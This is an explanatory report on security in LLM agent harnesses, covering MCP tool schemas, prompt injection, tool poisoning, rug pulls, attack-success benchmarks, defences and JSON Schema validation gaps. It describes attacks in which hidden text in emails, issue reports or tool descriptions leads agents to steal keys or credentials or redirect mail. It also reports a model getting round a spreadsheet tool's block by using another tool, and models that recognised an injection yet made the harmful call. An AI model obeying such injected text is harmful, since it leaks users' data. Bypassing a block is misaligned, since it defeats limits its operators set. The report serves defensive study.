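# Tool Schemas and Secret Handling in LLM Agent Harnesses: Unsolved Security Problems

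## How a harness turns model output into action

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot by itself open a file, send an email or look up a train time. In products that do these things, separate software called the agent harness carries them out. The harness gives the model context and tools, runs the tool calls that the model writes and returns the results. The model and harness together form an agent. Well-known examples include coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, which edit files and run commands for a programmer. Other agents read mail, search the web or work in company databases.

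Every action an agent takes passes through its harness. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, treats the harness in its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) as a natural control point for monitoring and enforcement. A model's mistake does limited damage while it is only text, and the harness determines whether it leads to an action such as deleting a directory or revealing a password to a stranger.

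### The harness and its neighbours

*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report for the United Nations University Institute in Macau, distinguishes the harness from the environment and the platform, which people often confuse with it. The environment is the world in which the agent acts, including files, browsers, databases, and web services. The platform is the commercial or institutional channel for delivering the agent, such as an app marketplace. The harness mediates between the model's output and the environment, keeps state between model invocations, limits which actions the model can choose, and holds memory and the means of recovery outside the model.

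A harness turns model output into action in a loop. The model keeps nothing between invocations, so the harness begins each round by assembling a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the tool schemas and any earlier results. The model continues that text, and the harness parses the output. If the output contains a tool call, the harness applies its permission policy, runs the call, appends the result to the conversation and invokes the model again. The loop ends when the model answers without a tool call or when it reaches a cap on the number of rounds; Liu found such a cap in every harness he examined. The loop matters for security because text that enters the conversation in the third round may well still be in the prompt in the thirtieth. If the harness also writes that text into long-term memory, it can reappear in a different task, a danger the Frontier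 Model Forum singles out.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks whether she will need an umbrella in Lisbon this week. Before the model sees her question, the harness has collected the schemas of the available tools and placed them in the model's context. One of them might look like this, in the format of the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page from the specification of a widely used standard:

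```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Returns the weather forecast for a city.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": { "type": "string", "description": "Name of the city" },
      "days": { "type": "integer", "description": "Days ahead, at most 7" }
    },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool. The description is ordinary prose, and the model relies largely on such descriptions to choose among tools. The part under `inputSchema` is written in JSON Schema, a formal notation for the shape that a piece of data must have, so a program can check a call against it. Here `city` must be text and `days` must be a whole number. The `required` line makes `city` compulsory and leaves `days` optional. The seven-day limit appears only in the description, so a program that checks calls against the schema would accept a request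 for 400 days.

The model then writes a call to match:

```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "arguments": { "city": "Lisbon", "days": 7 }
}
```

At this point, the call is only a text request for an action. The harness passes it to the guard, the component or person that decides whether a tool call may run. A typical guard confirms that the tool exists, compares the arguments with the schema and looks up the permission policy, which may allow the call, deny it or refer it to the user. A weather lookup changes nothing and reveals little, so most policies would allow it without prompting the user.

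The executor then carries out the call. The weather service requires an API key, a secret string that identifies the caller, so the executor attaches the key to the outgoing request. The key appears in neither the schema nor the call, and the model does not need it. Some designs give this step to a credential broker, a trusted component that keeps the key away from both the model and its code. The service returns the forecast, the harness appends it to the model's context, and the model tells the user to expect rain on Tuesday.

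Failed calls also return text. The Model Context Protocol distinguishes protocol errors, such as a request for a tool that does not exist, from execution errors, such as one caused by a date in the past. Under the protocol, clients should pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. These error messages therefore enter the context from outside, just as a forecast does.

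### The Model Context Protocol

A harness and its tools, such as the weather tool in the example, often come from different companies. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) defines an open protocol (MCP) for connecting applications built on language models to outside tools and data. The application, called the host, creates a client for each connection. Each client connects to exactly one server, which offers tools and runs them. A server may be a small program on the user's own machine or a remote service owned by a stranger. The client requests the server's list of tools, and the host gives their schemas to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the call and collects the result. In the terms used so far, the host and its clients are part of the harness, the guard is in the host, and the server is the executor. The protocol's maintainers released a revision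 in July 2026 that makes every request self-contained, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits.

This arrangement changes the security problem because tools that once came bundled with an application now come from independent authors. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security, calls this a supply-chain problem and notes that public registries hold tens of thousands of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. Under the design principles in MCP's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host enforces those boundaries. But the host also gathers context from all its clients for the model, so text from two servers that cannot communicate directly may still end up in the same prompt, where one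 server's text can affect how the model uses the other's tools.

### Who writes the text

When a model writes a tool call, its context already holds text from several parties with different interests. The operator (the person or company that configures and runs the agent) writes the standing instructions, and the other authors are harder to vouch for.

| Text | Author | What the harness can assume |
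|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Operator | Trusted |
| Request | User | Trusted within the user's own permissions |
| Tool schema | Whoever runs the tool server | Trusted only if the user or operator vouches for the server |
| Tool result or error message | Tool server, often relaying someone else's words | Untrusted unless someone vouches for both server and content |
| Web page, email, shared document | Outside author | Untrusted |
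| Tool call | Model | A proposal to check, since any of the other texts may have shaped it |

The MCP specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious server can also put instructions to the model in a tool's description, an attack known as tool poisoning.

A trusted server can return untrustworthy content. For example, a mail server that works correctly will still deliver a deceptive email. The harness can identify which connection a result arrived on, but the connection does not show who wrote the text in that result.

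### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

"Prompt injection", a term that dates from 2022, refers to text in untrusted content that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system instructs a model to score each CV against the requirements of a job, and one candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve the application. That line may decide the outcome, even though the candidate's only access to the system is through a document it will read.

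In that example the damage is a wrong score, but it grows once the model can call tools. An older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, helps explain this risk. A confused deputy is a program misled into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* took the idea from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

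The case is instructive because it was hard to say which line of code was wrong. Hardy considered the obvious repairs. Forbidding output to other directories would break legitimate uses. A check for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files, and someone would have to extend it whenever a new one appeared. As his colleagues added conditions, the rule for opening a file grew to fourteen logical operators. He concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the system, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given request. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would hand over a capability for the output file instead of its name, and could hand over only capabilities the user already had.

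An attacker can misuse an agent that reads mail, much as in the Tymshare incident. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, a message from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attacker cannot open the inbox, but the prompt injection can trick the agent into using the user's credentials to carry out these instructions.

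Confused deputies also occur in the software between harness and service, where an attack doesn't require manipulating the model. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes one in proxy servers, which pass requests on to another company's service. Under certain configurations, a malicious client can obtain authorisation codes without the user's proper consent.

### Attackers and security goals

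*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can access. An outside author needs the least access and controls a web page, email, ticket or code repository that an agent may later read. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a plug-in or a tool's manifest. For tool calls, the owner of a malicious MCP server also belongs in this group. A user of an agent that someone else operates may try to get more out of it than the operator intended, while an insider has access to logs, prompts or deployment settings. The survey also includes attackers who corrupt a model's training data, but they act before the harness is involved. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang expect real attackers to combine these positions. An agent can also cause damage without an attacker if it carries out a benign request in a way the user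 did not intend.

Against these attackers a harness should secure three things:

1. Only authorised calls run.
2. The call that the guard checked is the call that runs.
3. Credentials reach only the services for which they are meant.

The mail example violates the first goal. The agent is allowed to forward messages, but nobody with authority over the inbox wanted this message forwarded to this address.

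In the July 2026 revision of MCP, a tool call carries the tool's name in both the header and the body of the web request. The protocol's maintainers present this as a way for gateways to authorise calls from the header alone, but such a check protects the user only if the header and body name the same tool. The revision also lets a server respond to a call by requesting more input, after which the client resends the call with the answers attached. A guard that approved the original call then needs a rule for whether that approval covers the resent one.

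The weather key should go only to the weather service and never enter the model's context, but some minor credentials are in the context by design. MCP no longer keeps sessions, so its guidance is that servers that need to remember something, such as a shopping basket, should return an identifier for the model to include in later calls. If the server has no login, anyone with the identifier can use the basket, so the guidance recommends making the identifier hard to guess and limiting its lifetime.

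### Why the model cannot guarantee them

A model can't be relied on to tell the user's instructions from everyone else's and act only on the user's. Older software solved a similar problem by separating commands from data. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the values separate from the command so that the database engine never executes them.

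A language model has no equivalent place to make this separation. The harness joins instructions, schemas, emails and results into one sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, and the model predicts what comes next. The harness can mark the untrusted parts, and developers can train the model to prioritize the operator and the user. But the markers and instructions still reach the model in the same stream as the attacker's text, and training makes the model less likely to follow that text but does not rule it out. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", in contrast to Hardy's compiler, which could be repaired.

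His argument rests on how present models work, and he states it as a likelihood, so it does not rule out a future design that could enforce a boundary. It still applies to harnesses in use today, because an attacker can reword a message as often as he likes, and a model that resists most wordings cannot be guaranteed to resist them all. The Frontier Model Forum gives more credit to trained resistance and to classifiers that flag suspicious text, partly because strict rules alone may make an agent less useful. But it also recommends fixed limits on tools and actions, placed outside the model's reasoning, which no text in the context can override.

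That moves the burden to the guard, which receives the call but not the reason for it. Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer who asks a coding agent to summarise recent issue reports and update the documentation. One report contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. Because the agent runs with the developer's privileges, each step is an ordinary local action, and the log shows a series of legitimate-looking tool calls. According to the same review, audits between April and September 2025 disclosed exploitable flaws in Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and five other coding agents.

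David C relays a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that has opened a stranger's email would then be able to do only what the stranger could do. The rule would stop the mail attack and the theft of the developer's credentials. It would also stop the agent from answering the stranger's email with a date from the user's calendar, which may be what the user wanted. No current design settles how an agent can use the user's authority to act on what outsiders write without giving them some of that authority.

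## Tool descriptions that act as instructions

In tool poisoning, the attacker puts a malicious instruction in a tool's schema. The schema is in the model's context before the model calls any tool, so the attacker does not need to wait for the agent to open a malicious email.

Nobody can simply forbid instructions in schemas, because agents use tools worse without them. The weather tool with the seven-day limit, for example, works properly only if the model obeys the description that states the limit. Ordinary descriptions also include guidance on which tool suits a task, what to look up first and how to write a date. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 tools from 12 public MCP servers and found that seven had no argument descriptions, which frequently led the model to supply wrong values. But a model that acts on descriptions is open to influence from whoever writes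 them.

### When each text reaches the model

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) distinguishes three places where text from a server enters the context. Text in each place has the most influence at a different stage.

| Text | When it enters the context | What it mainly influences |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | When the client fetches the tool list, before any call | Which tool the model picks and what it does first |
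| Description of an argument | At the same moment, inside the schema | The value the model writes for that argument |
| Tool response | After the tool has run | What the model does next |

The stages overlap because argument descriptions are in the context when the model chooses a tool. The schema and the response differ more, since a response exists only once the tool has run. A guard that blocks the tool therefore also blocks its response, but a description can influence the model even if its tool never runs.

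Tool descriptions and tool results are also vulnerable to different attacks. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) moved attack texts from InjecAgent, a benchmark for injection through tool results, into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning mode on and never with it off. Texts written for descriptions succeeded 41.8% and 14.0% of the time, respectively. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a result is the newest item in the context, while a description is one static entry among many and has no effect unless it specifies when to act. A defence that performs well on poisoned results or web pages therefore needs separate testing on schemas.

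### Malicious from the start

In the simplest case, the tool's description is already malicious when the user installs it. Ye and colleagues give the example of a tool that uploads a file with a short note. Its description contains instructions for the model to read the user's private key, put it in the note and not mention doing so. The tool then uploads the file as expected, along with the key.

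An approval dialog may not help. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* that the dialogs in two popular clients, Claude Desktop and Cline, displayed every argument of a call, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values in full. A user can therefore approve a call without seeing that it contains a stolen key.

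Some hostile descriptions contain no order. Instead, they exaggerate the tool's merits so that the model chooses it over its rivals, which is profitable if the owner charges for each call. Ye and colleagues call these implicit attacks. Their real-world example involves Context7 and Exa, two servers that fetch programming documentation. The description of Exa's tool promises the "highest quality" and strongly encourages the model to use it for any task involving code. According to Ye and colleagues, a model may then choose Exa's tool even when the user has asked for Context7 by name. They classify this as poisoning, but judging by the wording alone, it could equally be ordinary marketing.

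### Changed after approval

When a user approves a tool, they approve its definition at that time. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) point out in *ETDI* that MCP clients typically do not fetch and check the whole definition again before each call. If the definition changes but the tool keeps its name, nothing prompts the user to review it again. Security researchers call an attack that changes the definition after approval a rug pull.

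Bhatt and colleagues describe a hypothetical tool that changes the desktop wallpaper every day. Some weeks after the user approves it, its owner alters the program on the server so that the tool also searches the Documents folder for financial files and uploads them. The name and version number stay the same, and the schema need not change either. The owner could instead rewrite the description to give the model a new instruction. A client can detect a rewritten description by comparing it with the old one, but it cannot detect a change in the server's program by comparing schemas.

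Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of eleven frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses, and found that none makes even the easier comparison between a new tool list and the previous one. The frameworks they tested request the list at most once per session. A rewritten description can therefore take effect at the start of the next session without notice to the user.

### Interference with another server's tool

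A poisoned description can also change how the model uses a different, trusted tool. Suppose an agent is connected to a legitimate mail server and to a second server whose tool looks like a background security check. The second tool's description contains a rule that outgoing mail must go to an attacker's address. When the user asks the agent to write to a colleague, the model calls the legitimate mail tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. The poisoned tool never runs, so a permission policy that forbids calls to it would not prevent the theft. The call also satisfies the mail tool's schema, because the attacker's address is a valid email address. MCP's separation of servers doesn't help either, because both descriptions are in the same context.

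Tools can also interfere with each other without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a spreadsheet server with two tools: one writes formulas and blocks unsafe ones, and the other writes any data to a cell. The formula tool's description did not mention the block. When a task called for an unsafe formula, the model tried the formula tool, which returned an error as intended. The model then bypassed the block by using the general tool to write the same formula.

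### How often the attacks succeed

MCPTox, released in August 2025, was the first large measurement of attacks through tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues started from 45 working MCP servers with 353 genuine tools and wrote 1,348 malicious test cases, though Huang and colleagues give the number as 1,312. In each case, they added one poisoned tool to the model's context beside a real server's tools, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the calls it wrote. An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description. Across 20 models and settings, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models rarely refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in under 3% of cases.

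Attacks that changed an argument of a call the user wanted succeeded most often, 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks that made the model call an additional tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user had asked for the function the poisoned tool claimed to offer, and 26.7% when the request was only related to that function. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder for the model to notice because the call still matches the request. A guard that checks only which tool the model chose would miss the change for the same reason.

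MCPTox ran none of the calls that models wrote, so these rates don't show how many a harness would have stopped. Its scoring also favors the models in one respect, because it counts an attack as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool itself. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failed attacks.

In November 2025, Huang and colleagues connected seven finished client products to a malicious server and tried four attacks on each: reading sensitive files, logging the user's activity, creating a deceptive link, and downloading and running a script. They report success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for the code editor Cursor, and conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their results and the models they list for each client only weakly support that conclusion.

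| Client | Model | Succeeded | Partly succeeded | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Several, by default setting | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

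Each percentage is based on four attacks, and a partial success counts as zero, so five of the seven clients score 0%. The clients also ran different models. The three that ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5 have identical totals, although a different attack partly succeeded in each. Huang and colleagues attribute the blocked file reads in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue to refusals by the model. Some differences clearly come from the client. Claude Code and Gemini CLI run in a text terminal, where the deceptive link could not appear, and Continue shows a link's real address when the user hovers over it. But five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions when the user added a server, and the other two checked them only partly.

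Shaikh and Montaruli separated the two influences by running the same models through different frameworks. Their study, due to be presented in November 2026, combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 set-ups, made up of 11 frameworks and a baseline that used OpenAI's API without a framework. The tools actually ran, with one server providing real file and web tools and another supplying the poisoned schemas. The researchers planted a secret in a shared folder and checked whether it reached an address that stood in for the attacker's.

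Of 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) counted as vulnerable. Theft of the secret was confirmed in 255 of these, or 2.8% of all runs with a verdict. In another 487, the agent contacted the attacker's address without delivering the secret. In most of the rest, it called a tool on the malicious server that only recorded the call. The 22.9% is therefore the rate at which agents acted on the poisoned text.

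The model made by far the larger difference. Success ranged from 0.4% against Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the twelve set-ups fell between 23% and 26%. The three exceptions had mechanical causes:

- Pydantic AI (16.6%) rejects two tools with the same name, and 14 of the scenarios reused a legitimate tool's name.
- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing request that an attack needed.
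- smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as program code with the descriptions as comments, which Shaikh and Montaruli think sidesteps training on more conventional formats.

No framework checked what the descriptions contained. The averages also don't show that the framework's effect depended partly on the model. The rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar set-ups.

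Newer models are not reliably safer. Anthropic's newest three scored below 2%, against 12.5% and 14.5% for two of its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2. In MCPTox, larger models and models with reasoning switched on tended to be easier to attack. The later results fit better with differences in how each company trains its models. They may also understate how vulnerable some models are, since the 45 scenarios derive from published techniques that a model could have met in training. A model can also recognise an attack without resisting it. In four of the ten runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the prompt injection in its output and then made the harmful call anyway. An operator who relies on a model's resistance also risks losing it, because the next model update could change it.

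### Scanning for suspicious wording

The simplest defence is a program that checks each description when the user adds a server and rejects suspicious ones. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for typical instruction phrases, encoded text and descriptions of more than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers. The phrase check accounted for all 20. Some of the attacks it missed were written as company policy or in another language, and others arrived through a channel other than the description.

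A clean scan shows only that the text contains none of the patterns on the list. An attacker can obtain the scanner and reword a description until it passes. Scanners also find little in implicit attacks, which praise a tool instead of giving orders. More elaborate defences can be evaded too. Ye and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues in which descriptions optimised by a program got past two methods that train models to ignore injected text and one that detects it.

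Scanners also need access to the schema. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 remote servers from two public registries and reached 76. Of those, 63 (82.9%) required a login to list their tools, so independent reviewers could not inspect their schemas in advance. Sohail could scan only seven servers, and all seven passed. The sample is small, and a client that has logged in can still scan what it receives. Logins protect a server's users, but they could also let the server identify reviewers and send them a cleaner description than it sends to customers.

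Framework developers have so far declined to do this. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library should pass on exactly what the server specifies. Microsoft and the company behind Haystack consider MCP servers to be ones the user has already chosen to trust.

### Pinning the approved schema

Pinning guards against changes made after approval. When the user approves a tool, the harness stores a hash of its schema (a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes). Whenever the server sends its tool list again, the harness recomputes the hash and, if it differs, blocks the tool until someone approves the new text. The hash must cover every field that reaches the model, including argument descriptions, because an attacker could otherwise put the new instruction in an unchecked field. The harness must also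 keep the hash between sessions, because the frameworks fetch the list only once per session.

Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this check but did not test it. A matching hash proves that the model is reading the text the user approved, but a description that was already malicious when the user approved it will match too. Honest developers also edit their descriptions, and the user has to decide whether to approve each edit. Huang and colleagues warn that people who see many approval requests get into the habit of accepting them.

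### Signed definitions

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an extension to MCP proposed by Bhatt and colleagues, adds proof of who wrote a schema. The provider uses a private key to sign the whole definition, including the description, argument schema, version number and required permissions. The client verifies the signature with the provider's public key, then looks up what the user approved earlier. The user must approve each new version. If the content has changed but the version number has not, the client treats the change as tampering and also requires new approval.

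A valid signature on a tool definition proves that the key holder issued it and that nobody altered it in transit. This prevents a stranger from passing off a copy of a well-known company's tool as the original. Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" mainly for that kind of impersonation, so they can claim that signatures counter it. Signatures do not prevent tool poisoning in the sense used here, because the owner of a malicious server can sign a poisoned description with a valid key.

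ETDI also partly covers the server's behaviour. A tool definition can include a hash of the server's interface contract, which formally specifies the requests the server accepts and the responses it returns, so a change in the contract forces a new version. But the contract does not specify what the server does with the data, so the wallpaper tool could start collecting documents without any change to its contract. ETDI remains a design with demonstration code, and Bhatt and colleagues report no measurements of how well it protects users or how much of a burden renewed approvals would place on them.

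### Descriptions generated from code

TRUSTDESC discards the developer's description and writes a new one from the tool's source code. It works in three steps:

1. A program traces which functions the tool can reach, and a language model removes branches that the tool never uses.
2. A model describes the remaining code. Comments are gone by this stage, names longer than 20 characters have been cut, and a filter takes out promotional words, since an attacker could use any of these to influence the new description.
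3. An agent tries out the claims in the draft by running the tool, and TRUSTDESC deletes claims that fail.

Generated descriptions can work better than the originals. In tests by Ye and colleagues, an agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the developers' descriptions and 87.7% with the generated ones. Generation took about 26 seconds and cost just over one US cent per tool with the cheapest commercial model. They also collected seven published attacks, read the new descriptions, and found that none of the malicious wording had survived. They did not rerun the attacks.

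In a harder test, an attacking model spent 15 rounds renaming functions and variables in one copy of a tool to make an agent prefer it to an otherwise equal copy. The agent chose the renamed copy between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference. Ye and colleagues emphasise that the rate did not climb from round to round, but an attacker would publish the version from the best round. Some of the 67.4% peak may be due to chance, since the test used only 12 tools.

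There is good evidence that a description generated by TRUSTDESC matches the code as it was analysed. The method assumes that the code is not malicious and leaves detecting malicious code to malware scanners. It also needs the source code, so it does not cover closed or remote tools. Ye and colleagues randomly selected 20 servers for their evaluation and had to drop eight that were remote or required a paid account.

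### Planning in isolation from descriptions

A harness could also limit which models see a tool's description. One model would plan the task from the user's request and short tool summaries that the operator had written or checked. A separate model would see a third party's full description only when the plan reached that tool, and could only fill in that tool's arguments. The poisoned security check could not redirect an email, because the model that addressed the email would never have seen the check's description.

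If the separation holds, one server's prose did not shape the use of another server's tool. That would address the most successful attacks in MCPTox, but the malicious tool itself would still be unsafe to use. Ye and colleagues raise this objection to IsolateGPT, a system by Wu and colleagues that keeps malicious behaviour from spreading through benign tools but cannot prevent harm inside the malicious tool. The upload tool with the poisoned note would still receive whatever its own description could lead the second model to include. Someone also has to write and maintain the trusted summaries, and a planner that knows little about its tools will make worse plans. The frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined all pass the server's description directly to the model, so their results do not show how much isolation would help or what its drawbacks would be.

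### What no check on a schema can decide

Six of the nine harmless descriptions that the scanner wrongly flagged mentioned another tool on the same server, for instance to recommend it for a particular kind of file. This advice is useful, but it has the same form as an attack that steers the model away from the tool the user wanted. Similarly, a company's own mail tool might legitimately require the model to copy every message to an archive for auditors, and a poisoned description could contain the same words. Whether the instruction is harmless depends on who owns the archive address and whether the user agreed to the copying. Neither fact is in the description, so a validator that reads only the schema cannot determine whether the instruction is harmless.

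A tool on a remote server may become unsafe even after its schema has been correctly judged safe. The owner of the weather service could start recording every city that each user asks about, or sell the list, without changing the description, its hash or its signature. The forecasts would still be accurate, and none of these defences would reveal the change, because the client has access only to its own requests and the server's responses.

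## Checking arguments against a schema

A tool schema contains descriptions that guide the model and a formal part that an ordinary program, called a validator, uses to reject malformed calls before they run. The validator contains no language model, so persuasive text has no effect on it. But it checks only the form of a call, so a well-formed call can still do harm.

### What a validator establishes

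The author of the weather tool can put its seven-day limit into the formal part as well as the description:

```json
"days": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 7 }
```

A validator now rejects 400, 2.5 or the word "seven" as the number of days. It also rejects a call without the required `city`. The `enum` keyword restricts a field to a list of permitted values, such as "celsius" and "fahrenheit". The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, demonstrates such checks with a financial ledger program that runs only after the arguments pass validation. The agent repairs calls that fail.

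Some keywords check less than their names suggest, so a schema's author may rely on a check that never runs. API Design Matters' *Master JSON Schema's Subtleties* points out that `minimum` applies only if the value is a number. Without the `type` keyword, the schema above would accept any text for `days`. Similarly, `format` can declare that a string is an email address, but the Python validation library python-jsonschema doesn't check formats by default.

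An argument can pass a complete schema check and still not be what the user meant. "Lisbon" is valid text whether the user is travelling to Portugal or to Lisbon, Ohio. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) therefore separates the number of calls that fit the schema from the number that contain exactly the right arguments.

### Undeclared fields

Suppose the model adds `"units": "celsius"` to its forecast call, although the schema declares only `city` and `days`. The call is still valid because JSON Schema allows extra fields by default, according to the *object* page of its official guide. To reject extra fields, the schema's author must set `additionalProperties` to `false`, which makes it a closed schema.

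Open schemas let a tool's owner add a field without causing older validators to reject it, but components treat the extra field differently. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, found that the official MCP software kits they tested drop undeclared fields before the tool runs, while the gateways whose source code they read forward every field when translating a call between providers' formats. If a guard inspects only declared fields, an extra field can therefore reach the tool uninspected.

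The guard can keep its own closed copy of a schema, so operators don't have to wait for the tool's owner to close it. Each nested object must be closed separately. In a schema built from several parts, `additionalProperties` covers only the fields declared in its own part and would reject legitimate fields from the others. A newer keyword, `unevaluatedProperties`, takes all the parts into account. Schemas for tools without arguments need closing too. According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation, a schema that specifies only the type "object" accepts an object with any fields, while the closed form given there accepts only an empty object.

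### A default value that bypasses a limit

A call can also cause trouble by leaving something out. Consider a tool that retrieves customer records:

```json
{
  "name": "list_customers",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": { "type": "string" },
      "limit": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "default": 1000 }
    },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

The company lets its agent retrieve at most 100 records at a time, so the guard rejects any call with a `limit` above 100. A user asks about customers in Lisbon, and the model writes only `{ "city": "Lisbon" }`.

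1. The validator finds a city, which is text, and no limit, which is optional. The call passes.
2. The guard looks for a limit above 100. There is no limit in the call, so it finds nothing to refuse.
3. The executor fills in the default and returns 1,000 records, ten times what the policy allows.

Nobody attacked the system, and the validator was right to ignore the default. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force, forbids keywords to modify the data during validation. A schema may indicate that a change is desirable, but applications decide how to make it. In test cases from the Go programming language's MCP package, `default` does nothing if the field is missing. In one of them, the default violates the schema's own rules, and a call that omits the field is still valid. Adding `"maximum": 100` to the schema above would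 therefore not help. The validator would reject an explicit 1,000 but accept the omission, and the executor would fill in 1,000 as before.

One repair is to make the omission invalid. The operator gives the guard and the model a stricter schema in which `limit` is compulsory and has a maximum:

```json
"properties": {
  "city": { "type": "string" },
  "limit": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 100 }
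},
"required": ["city", "limit"]
```

The original call now fails, and the model tries again with `"limit": 100`. The guard can check that number, and the executor has no missing value to fill in. This works even if the default of 1,000 exists only in the server's code. But someone has to identify every field the permission policy depends on and rewrite the schema for each.

Alternatively, the harness can fill in the schema's defaults before the guard checks the call. The call then becomes `{ "city": "Lisbon", "limit": 1000 }`, and the guard rejects it. When the guard approves a filled-in call, the harness must send that version to the executor instead of the model's original. This fix covers every default declared in the schema, but it can't fill in undeclared ones.

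### Different versions of the notation

JSON Schema has several versions, and the `$schema` keyword states which one a schema uses. If the keyword is missing, the Model Context Protocol specifies version 2020-12. JSON Schema itself specifies no default; the May 2026 draft by Dusseault and colleagues leaves the behaviour "implementation-defined", so each validator may choose its own version.

The result of a check can depend on which version of JSON Schema the validator uses. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested a schema that used an older syntax for list items. Validators set to an earlier version, draft-07, accepted the schema and rejected the arguments, while those set to 2020-12 rejected the schema itself. A harness therefore needs a rule for schemas its validator can't use, because if it skips the check, the call goes through with its arguments unchecked.

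Model providers add their own restrictions. The 2020-12 keyword `oneOf` requires a value to match exactly one of several alternatives. In the tests by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's strict mode each rejected all 80 requests that used it, while OpenAI's default mode accepted them. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol allows any 2020-12 keyword, so a schema can now comply with the protocol and still be rejected by a major provider.

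### How common the gaps are

In November 2026, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz reported a survey of the schemas of 5,778 tools on 106 servers. The sample comprised the 100 most-used servers in the public registry Smithery and six official reference servers. Every schema, in the form the registry supplied, accepted undeclared fields at the top level. Only 0.2% of tools had a schema that named a version of JSON Schema. Only 10.7% of tools declared a default value, but 60.4% of servers had at least one such tool.

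The 5,778 tools used 4,693 distinct schemas. For each schema, the researchers compared the verdicts of two validator programs under two versions of the notation. They also compared a call that left out the fields with defaults against the same call with the defaults filled in. The results differed for 558 schemas (11.9%) on 64 servers. For 17 of these, the validators disagreed about whether the schema was valid. The other 541 have the same gap as the customer tool, in that the arguments the executor receives depend on whether some component fills in the defaults. The gap does damage only if the guard's decision depends on one of those fields, and the survey could not measure how often it does.

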